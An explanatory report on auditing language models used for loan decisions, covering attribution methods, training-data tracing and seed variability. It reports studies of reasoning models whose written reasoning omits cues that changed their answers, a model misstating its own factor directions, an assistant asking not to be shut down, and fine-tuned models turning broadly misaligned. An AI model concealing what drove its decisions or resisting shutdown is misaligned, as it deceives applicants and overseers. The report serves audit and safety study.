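This leaves a US lender with more freedom than the law seems to intend. The CFPB's commentary requires lenders to give every principal reason, but it partly leaves the choice of comparison to them, and that choice helps determine which reasons are principal. If a notice lists four reasons, a lender could choose a comparison that ranks an embarrassing reason fifth, and so omit it without stating anything false. To prevent this, the lender should fix the comparison in advance, use it for every applicant and record why it chose it. Averages over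 all applicants who narrowly passed are safer than similar applicants chosen by the lender, because the commentary's own method uses those averages.

### When attribution methods disagree

These methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of the answers to its survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

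*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many explanation methods calculate different quantities. This explains much of their disagreement. A conflict is evidence of a fault only if both methods use the same score, reference and way of altering the input. The lender still has to decide which quantity to report in the single letter a refused applicant receives.

Pratama and Tseng compared LIME with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, on a dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors, but only one of their top three. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. A lender that reports four reasons could send noticeably different letters depending on which method it used.

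The same study shows how a correct attribution can mislead. An earlier default ranked sixteenth of 17 factors, apparently because the model relied on a loan grade that already took credit history into account. A notice based on the ranking would omit the default, even though it had worsened the grade. The lender couldn't just cite the grade either, because US rules don't accept a failure to meet internal standards as a reason.

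### The model's own stated reasons

A language model can state its reasons after a decision, when someone asks, or write out its reasoning before it answers. The model generates both kinds of text the same way it generates any other text. Training rewards text that people or automatic checks judge to be good, and that text may not accurately describe the computation that led to the decision.

AlMarri and colleagues asked three small open-weight models whether factors such as the ratio of debts to income would help or hurt a loan application. They then compared the answers with Shapley values for each model's predictions on 250 loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. The answers and Shapley values mostly agreed for the factors they examined closely. But Gemma 2 9B answered that a high debt ratio hurts an application, while its Shapley values showed that high ratios raised the predicted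 chance of repayment. An applicant who was told that her debts counted against her could have been misinformed, because they may have helped her. The test was rough, since the question was about loans in general and the Shapley values were estimated from only a few sampled orderings of the factors.

A lender might instead calculate the attributions itself and have a language model put them into plain English. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with a model of 2.7 billion weights and checked one letter closely. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the letter didn't mention it. Instead, her age, income and plan to start a business were cited as counting against her, although the attributions showed that all three lowered her risk. One letter from a small, old model can't establish an error rate, and a current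 model would probably do better. A program can catch such mistakes by comparing each factor in the text, and its direction, with the attributions. For a US notice, the lender could avoid the risk by using a fixed template, since the notice only has to name the factors.

A lender can also ask the model for a counterfactual and test it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested counterfactuals from ten open-weight models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to try to change its own answer, and then classified the edited version. The researchers counted an edit as faithful if the answer changed. Each doubling of model size raised the share of faithful edits by about 12 percentage points.

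Asking the model to name its key evidence before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but the edits changed the model's answer less often. A lender that judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the worse method. The texts were film reviews and pairs of short sentences, which are much simpler than loan files, but the procedure would work for loans too. The model can suggest any number of changes, and the lender can rerun the application with each one and keep only those that lead to approval.

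### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers test whether that text is an accurate record of the decision by adding a cue to the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a cue and once with each of six cues pointing to a wrong answer. One cue was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the cue had very probably influenced it, and Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence.

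The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 such switches. Another language model, acting as judge, found that the model had acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Acknowledgement was rarest, at 35.5%, when the cue was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. Model size did not reliably predict the rate. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the fully open model that the lender might use, acknowledged 81.0% of the cues, while QwQ-32B, a Qwen model of the same size, acknowledged 56.3%.

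These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The wording of the cues also matters. Young notes that a 2025 study found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% in the new experiment, and attributes part of the difference to more explicit cues.

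The final answers, which an applicant would be most likely to see, contained far fewer acknowledgements of the cue. By a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the figures were 89.6% and 1.3%. Answers to multiple-choice questions are often short, so brevity rather than concealment may explain some of the gap. Even so, a lender that keeps only the final answer would lose the more informative text.

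The lender could run the same experiment on its own system by adding a note such as "the branch manager expects a refusal" to 1,000 old applications. If 100 recommendations change to refusal and 40 of their explanations mention only debts and income, those 40 are incomplete at best. The test finds only omissions that someone thought to look for, and in ordinary use nobody knows which detail in a file affected the recommendation. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so even an accurate explanation may cover less of what produced the answer.

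Stated reasons are therefore useful guesses about why a model made a decision, but the lender should confirm them by rerunning the model. They aren't enough on their own for a law that requires the factors "actually considered or scored".

### Letting a scorecard decide

The main alternative is to use the language model only to extract facts and a conventional scorecard to make the decision. The model might fill in a form with 12 fields, such as monthly income, monthly debt payments and late payments in the past two years.

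Because the scorecard only adds up points, each field contributes the same number of points whatever the other fields contain. There are no joint effects to divide among the fields, so the lender doesn't need a Shapley calculation. It still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, but it can read the contributions directly instead of estimating them. If the lender also refuses some applicants automatically, for example after a bankruptcy, the CFPB's commentary requires the notice to name the specific factor that triggered the refusal.

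The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that no explanation of a complex model can match it completely, because an explanation that did would make the original model unnecessary. If a simpler model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which. Even full agreement wouldn't prove that the two models use the same factors. A formula that uses race might closely match a model that uses only age and criminal record, because these are correlated with race, and so give a false and inflammatory reason for the model's decisions.

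This argument is strongest against LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler formula. It is weaker against a counterfactual that the lender has confirmed, since that is an exact statement about two applications. Rudin also objects to counterfactuals because the easiest change differs from person to person. A nurse who can take extra shifts might find it easier to earn €500 more than to cut her debt payments by €250, and the lender's formula doesn't take her circumstances into account.

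Rudin proposes that the law forbid complex models in certain high-stakes uses where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. The lender could do this voluntarily by documenting the scorecard's back-test results next to the language model's. That would also give it a better justification for its choice of model than most developers can offer.

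### Does a simple model lose accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth", at least for structured data with meaningful factors. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions much more.

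Credit data support her less clearly. In Pratama and Tseng's tests, logistic regression, the usual basis for a scorecard, had an AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.954 for their combination of complex models. At the cutoffs they chose, logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 of 5,095 good borrowers, while the combination flagged 40. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports a gain of 0.057 over logistic regression on Taiwanese data from adding a machine-learned correction to a scorecard. It also cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of models consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05.

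A compromise of this kind can leave some groups with less clear explanations than others. When Kanziga and colleagues applied their method to survey data from East Africa, the share of results dominated by the opaque correction was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points higher for people with at most primary education than for those with more. The model was predicting who had a bank account, not who would repay a loan, but a lender could find a similar pattern, with the people who most need a clear explanation the least likely to get one.

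Other interpretable models can do better than logistic regression, though. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as XGBoost, a leading complex method. These machines add up one curve per factor, plus terms for some pairs of factors, so a person can look at each part. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes a method for building point tables that a loan officer could add up by hand, often with little loss of accuracy. The lender should compare its language model with these methods, not only with an old scorecard.

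All these results concern tables of figures, where language models have no obvious advantage. In AlMarri and colleagues' test, a conventional machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.73, while three language models without fine-tuning scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Fine-tuning may change this, and *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) mentions a 2024 study in which fine-tuned language models beat conventional ones. The better reason to use a language model is that it can read free text. To measure how much this helps, the lender would have to back-test the scorecard on form fields alone, the scorecard with facts extracted from the text, and the language model deciding by itself. If the language model's AUC is only 0.01 higher than that of the scorecard with extracted facts, the gain hardly justifies using a model whose decisions are harder to explain. An advantage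 of that size can make little practical difference. Pratama and Tseng's system had an AUC 0.014 higher than the next best model, but missed only six fewer of 1,422 defaults.

### What the extraction step leaves unexplained

The scorecard shows how the points follow from the form, but not why the language model filled in the form as it did. For a plain fact such as income, this hardly matters, because a loan officer can check it against the payslip. The lender can make checking easier by having the model mark the passage it took each figure from.

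Small errors add up, however. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 factors will contain a mistake. With 12 fields and the same error rate, the share is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$$

or about 23,000 of 200,000 applications. Many of these errors wouldn't change the decision, but they may not fall evenly. A model that misreads payslips in one language, or overlooks income from seasonal work, will put some groups at a disadvantage before the scorecard adds a single point. The lender should therefore measure extraction errors by group. It should also change names and addresses in test files to see whether the extracted income changes, which it never should.

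Fields that call for judgement are a bigger problem. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* describes earlier work in which ChatGPT inferred borrowers' personality traits from their loan descriptions, and a separate classifier used those traits. The review *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025) also lists a system that combines extracted traits with financial data. Nobody can check a trait like "low conscientiousness" against a payslip. If it lowered an applicant's score by 20 points, the scorecard would show the deduction, but the real reason for the refusal would again be hidden in the language model. Even "stable employment" is partly a judgement, so the lender would do better to extract the start date of each job and let the scorecard apply a written rule.

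An extraction error can also produce a notice that correctly reports why the system refused an applicant, even though the refusal was based on wrong information about her. If the model misses her second job, the scorecard refuses her for low income, and the notice correctly lists "income" as the factor scored. A US notice needn't include the income figure, so she might never discover the mistake. A lender that uses this design should send her the extracted figures along with the reasons, so that she can correct them.

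## Can an output be traced back to the training data?

Changing an application and rerunning the model can show which parts of the application mattered, but not where the model learned to treat them that way. An auditor has to search the training data to find that out, and a fully open release is far more useful for this than weights alone. Text matching looks for training passages that share wording with an output. Influence estimation estimates how the output would have changed if the model had been trained without a given example.

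### Matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares a response from one of Ai2's Olmo models with everything the model was trained on. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest version of each match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
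2. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the user's prompt and the response.

The search is fast because Ai2 has sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase takes about 40 comparisons instead of a pass through trillions of tokens. On 98 real conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the main steps took 4.46 seconds on a server without AI chips.

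The matches are often only loosely relevant. GPT-4o scored the top-ranked document 1.82 on average for relevance, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top five 1.50. It rated 55.1% of the top five as relevant. A human expert had given similar scores to an earlier version.

Exact matching also fails when text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name interrupted the match.

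### Estimating influence

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the outputs. Nobody can do that for billions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

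Here z is a training example, z′ is the output under investigation, θ* is the trained weights and L is the prediction error. The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) is a list with one number per weight, showing how the error on z would change if that weight rose slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradients, averaged over the training data, change as the weights change. If there are n training examples, multiplying ∇L(z, θ*) by the inverse of H and dividing by n estimates how the weights would have differed without z. 𝓘/n is the estimated rise in the error on z′ after removing z. A large positive value means z supported the output.

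For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to 4, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10. With half the squared distance as the error, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would shift the weight by −6/4, to 2.5. The true average of the other three numbers is 2, so the formula gets the direction right but underestimates the shift. For a simple average, this gap shrinks as n grows.

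Language models cause more serious problems. The formula is valid only if training has reached a true minimum of the error, and developers usually stop earlier. The Hessian of a model with 32 billion weights would also have about 10²¹ entries. The crudest remedy is to leave out the Hessian and compare gradients directly. EK-FAC, a common alternative, treats the layers separately and approximates each layer's part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. Other methods, such as TrackStar, also compress the gradients. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights, but could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. The paper warns that influence functions in neural networks match the results of actual retraining poorly and describe a more local effect around the trained weights.

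*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a newer method, avoids most of these approximations. It works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a slight change in each example's weighting would have altered the final output. It holds the random seed and the order of the data fixed, so the result applies to one particular model. In a test that removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data of a model with 2 billion weights, the predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 0.97. The predictions get worse as more data is removed.

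### How closely estimates agree with retraining

An early study of language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. Two newer software libraries allow a more detailed comparison. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2, then retrained it 400 times with different parts of the data missing. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed one text at a time and replayed the training, on GPT-2 and two larger models. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

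| Method | What it uses | GPT-2, 400 retrained models | GPT-2, one text removed | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Olmo 3, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every training step | 0.98 | 0.83 | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence | every training step, with some shortcuts | not tested | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SOURCE | a few checkpoints | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.28 | out of disk space |
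| EK-FAC | final weights | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | final weights, compressed gradients | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The methods that follow the whole training run perform best, but outsiders can use them least often. As Quirke and colleagues point out, anyone who downloads a model such as Llama or Qwen gets only the final checkpoint, so they can apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to their own fine-tuning. The correlations for the larger models also come from very short runs of 512 texts and 16 updates, or about 65,000 tokens. The *dattri-LLM* software can process models with up to 110 billion weights, but that result concerns speed and memory, and nobody has checked the accuracy of the estimates against a full pretraining run.

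Randomness in training also makes outputs harder to trace. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, note that training twice on the same data can give different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data differ. According to Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, an example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to ask about the specific model in use or about the models this data usually produces.

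### Audit questions that the data can answer

Published training data is most useful for checking whether it contains specific material. To find out whether a developer trained on test questions, an auditor can search the data for their text. A match shows that the questions are there, but a search can miss reworded versions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolTalk2, the published post-training data of SmolLM3, includes synthetic questions derived from the training set of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This is legitimate, because the test's creators supplied the training set for practice. But the model's GSM8K score then partly reflects practice on very similar questions, and a search for the test questions themselves might find nothing.

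The same kind of search can show whether the data includes a person's name and address or long passages of a copyrighted book. The auditor must search the final training mix rather than the larger pool.

Finding the source of a false statement is harder. Suppose the lender's model wrongly writes that an applicant's employer has gone bankrupt. A text search might find an old article about a company with a similar name, which a loan officer could then read in context. An influence estimate might also find articles that use different words. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested this by planting false facts in training data, for example replacing Italy with Canada. After retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, the model repeated the false facts less often, and attribution methods outperformed simpler searches.

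Other tests favour plain keyword search. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) think the results conflict because each benchmark differs in several ways at once. For *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, they taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion weights, varying one condition at a time. When one document stated each fact, an influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10%, and the share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names. Using a different error measure and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document improved the influence methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, so part of their weakness is fixable.

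To test tracing on real facts, Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained it again without the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, such as Paris and France. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the data, the first model answered about 660 correctly. The second failed on only 261 of those. It also got some facts right that the first had got wrong, apparently because a competing answer had been removed. For example, it could name Prague as the Czech capital once "Warsaw" was no longer a competing answer. For the 261 facts that depended on the removed sentences, at most 26% of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained both halves. With one method, two thirds mentioned only one half. The top result will therefore usually not be the "source" an auditor expects, even if it did influence the model.

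### Why a refusal has no single source

Text matching is of little use when the output is a recommendation. The word "refuse" appears in millions of documents, and an auditor learns nothing about the applicant from a match. If the model also writes a justification, OLMoTrace can find the origin of some of its phrases, but the justification may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

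The tool's developers warn against treating a matching passage as the cause of an output. The model might have written the same phrase without that document, having learned the wording from thousands of others. A passage can also influence an output without sharing its words. Grosse and colleagues examined a response in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared only short phrases with the response. For a model with 52 billion weights, they shared its theme, and included a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. But influence fell almost to zero when a text contained the same key phrases in reverse order, so a passage that looks like an obvious source may have contributed almost nothing.

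Influence estimates come closer to what the lender wants to know, but they usually produce a very long list of documents. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many texts. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a small model less toxic by deleting the documents that influence functions ranked as most responsible. Deleting the top 10% cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half the documents cut it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Suppressing particular tokens worked much better, which suggests that whole documents were the wrong unit to target.

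The same is probably true of credit decisions. Suppose the model learned to associate high debt with default from 8,000 of the lender's 40,000 past applications, and that together these add 0.2 to an applicant's predicted risk. If they contribute equally, each adds 0.000025. Removing any one of them would leave the refusal unchanged, so no single past application explains it. The effects may not add up this simply. If 4,000 such applications would have been enough for the model to learn the association, removing a few hundred of the 8,000 might have no effect at all. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of influence functions, which may miss examples that matter only as a group.

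The closest experiment to the lender's case is a second task in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. The model learned invented rules for sending objects to one of two queues. Each rule depended on a single property, such as whether a vehicle had stalled, while a loan decision depends on many properties at once. No standard influence method found more than 32% of the documents that taught the rule behind an answer.

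The law entitles the applicant to reasons drawn from her own application. Even a perfect list of the training records that influenced the decision would not provide them, because those records are other people's files, which the lender has no right to show her.

The lender can still use influence estimates to find faults in its own fine-tuning data. Ilyas and Engstrom put the cost of tracing each output with MAGIC at three to five times the cost of training. Using the earlier estimate of $32 for a fine-tuning run, tracing one refusal would cost $96 to $160. Tracing it through the base model's pretraining would cost $5 million to $8 million. To use MAGIC, the lender would probably have to fine-tune a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, as Quirke and colleagues did with a model of 7 billion weights.

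Suppose the 50 training applications that most influenced a puzzling refusal come mostly from one branch, where an officer refused nearly everyone with seasonal work. To check whether that branch's files caused the refusal, the lender can fine-tune the model ten times with them and ten times without them, using different random seeds, for about $640 in computing. If the refusal disappears only when the files are left out, the lender has good evidence that they caused it.

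The lender should choose its attribution method before it sees the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. A developer accused of training on a novel, for instance, could present only the method that ranks the novel low.

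### When the training data is unpublished

Without the training data, an auditor can only look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. It works because models tend to assign higher probability to texts they were trained on than to new ones.

These tests are unreliable for pretraining data. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains that the signal is hard to isolate because there is so much data and because texts inside and outside it are similar. A model may predict a news report well because it trained on that report, or because it trained on others about the same event. To measure how often a test raises a false alarm, an auditor needs comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data, and there may be no way to obtain these for an undisclosed web collection. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership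 Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr titled "Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data".

False alarms matter most when few of the tested texts were in the training data. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 documents, of which 10 were in the training data, with a test that catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test flags about 6 documents correctly and 50 wrongly, so nearly nine out of ten flags are false. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) calls for better benchmarks for these tests.

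Membership tests work much better on fine-tuned models, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). For the lender, this is mainly a risk. Fine-tuning went through the same 40,000 applications several times, so someone with the fine-tuned weights and a copy of a person's application might be able to tell that the person had once applied for a loan. The lender should keep those weights confidential, even though anyone can download the base model.

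Prompting for memorised text gives stronger evidence when it succeeds. The auditor enters the opening words of a work and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 open-weight models. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter novel from its first few words. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that, although the model may have learned the text from copies on other websites. A failed attempt proves very little, since models can't recite much of the text they train on.

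A better solution would be for the developer to search its own data. OLMoTrace works for any model if whoever runs it has the full training data. A developer that won't publish its data could therefore answer a regulator's queries, or let an auditor run them under a confidentiality agreement.

### Missing data and data written by other models

Published data doesn't always stay available. LAION-5B, an image collection that outsiders once used to audit many models, contained links and captions rather than images, so auditors could lose access to a picture whenever a website removed it. LAION took the collection offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version the following year. An auditor who has only the cleaned version can't see everything that earlier models trained on.

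An auditor can also search the wrong version of the training data by accident. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used a ready-made index of the Dolma v1.7 dataset to study Olmo 2 models. OLMoTrace searches a different collection, olmo-mix-1124, for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2. The 2026 study could trace its Llama 3 models only to their post-training data, because Meta hasn't published the rest.

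The safest course is to keep a copy of the exact dataset, which can be practical even when the dataset is large. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts the pretraining data of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 at 23.7 terabytes, which would fit on two large hard disks.

A copy of the training data doesn't show where another model's text came from, such as the Qwen answers in Olmo 3's post-training data. If OLMoTrace matches a phrase to one of those answers, the auditor has found the right document but not what led Qwen to write it. Influence estimates have the same limit, because they cover only the examples Olmo itself trained on. If Qwen had picked up a prejudice against people from one region, its answers could have passed some of it on to Olmo without quoting the texts that caused it. The lender couldn't trace that prejudice to its source but could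 still test its own model for it.

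## Why does knowing how a model was trained not show how it works?

A fully open release lets an auditor search the training data, read the code and, with enough computing, repeat parts of the training. Someone who has checked all this might expect to know how the model works. The argument for that has three premises:

1. The recipe fixes the training process.
2. The training process fixes the weights.
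3. The weights fix the model's behaviour.

All three are close to true. A prose recipe usually omits the random seed and the exact order of the data, but a developer can publish those too, and training that repeats bit for bit then gives the same weights every time. In symbols,

$$\theta = T(D, h, s), \qquad y = f_\theta(x)$$

where D is the data, h the settings, s the seed and data order, T the training process and θ the weights. For the lender, x is an application and y the model's recommendation.

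The premises don't imply that someone who knows the recipe understands the model, because known facts can determine an answer that nobody can work out. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. An auditor with the whole recipe could run T and then f to get the recommendation for any applicant, and still not know how the model reached it. To know that, the auditor would need a theory that predicts from the data and settings what procedure a model will learn, and nobody has one. Scaling laws predict that average prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes particular skills that appear abruptly, and in some training runs but not others. Even the Olmo 3 team had to choose its data mix by experiment.

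An auditor reading ordinary source code can find a rule, such as one that subtracts 20 points when debt payments exceed 40% of income, and predict how it will affect a future applicant. The base model's training code has no line about debts, and the same code would produce a translator with different data. Large conventional programs also behave in ways their developers didn't expect, but a programmer can trace that behavior to the lines that caused it.

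Knowing how a model was trained does support some conclusions, mostly negative ones. For example, if the training data ends in June 2025, the model can't have learned about a bankruptcy in August 2025 from that data.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Researchers test how fully a training procedure determines a model's behavior by repeating the training and changing only the random seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" implies "the doctor visited the lawyer".

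According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful versions had learned to use grammar, while the others had learned something close to comparing the words and ignoring their order. The ordinary test couldn't distinguish them. In a loan file, a model that ignores word order could confuse "I owe my brother €5,000" with "my brother owes me €5,000", because they contain nearly the same words. A current model with 32 billion weights would probably not make this mistake, but it may rely on some other shortcut that nobody has thought to test for.

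D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could return any of many models that do about equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. One way to write this set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{*} = \{\, f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

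where R(f) is a model's error on those cases, R_min the lowest achievable error and ε a small tolerance. Training returns one member of the set, and the seed can decide which.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9% and hardly varied. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, and the spread between models was more than 20 times as large. In another experiment, closer to lending, they produced 100 versions of BERT that rated how similar two sentences are, and measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. All the versions were about equally good at the task, but the correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A lender using one of these versions couldn't have learned from the training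 recipe how strongly it stereotyped.

Newer language models show similar effects. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layers of a small Qwen model with random numbers 80 times and continued training each version on the same mix of data. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the mix, some versions learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero, with few in between. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models built from 25 data recipes. They found that the individual pretraining run had much more influence than the recipe on which harmful requests a model failed to refuse.

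Some evidence suggests that different seeds can produce similar models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of small models and found highly consistent training across seeds, apart from some outliers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model three times as large learned the format every time. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grow more alike again late in training, while those of the smallest never do. The seed may therefore matter less for the lender's base model than for these small ones. Nobody is likely to test this directly, because 50 pretraining runs at that size would cost about $80 million.

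The lender can check how much its own fine-tuned model's decisions depend on the random seed, because ten runs with different seeds would cost about $320. Two models that each decide 90% of cases correctly can still disagree on up to 20% of applicants, because their mistakes may not overlap. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports such disagreements over individual patients among medical models whose overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. If the version in use refused an applicant whom seven of the lender's ten versions would have approved, she was refused partly because of the random seed, which has nothing to do with her application.

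### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that are not apparent from the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, including personal finance. For each kind, they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and gave it 44 unrelated prompts. Both kinds of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, the subtle ones slightly more so, while correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment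 generalization* (2025) describes, for example, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance that suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

Open-weight models behave similarly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. An accurate data card could have read "several thousand answers recommending risky investments". A careful reader of that card would have expected bad investment advice, but few would have predicted misaligned answers on other subjects.

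It is less clear how often this happens with ordinary data. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the original model was slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question site and saw some misalignment even from the answers users had rated highest.

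Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but doubt that it is robust. Their Qwen model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and then to resist a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. This is a good reason not to treat every published result as a general law. It also makes it harder to predict from a training recipe how a model will behave, because few people documenting a dataset would think to mention the average length of its answers.

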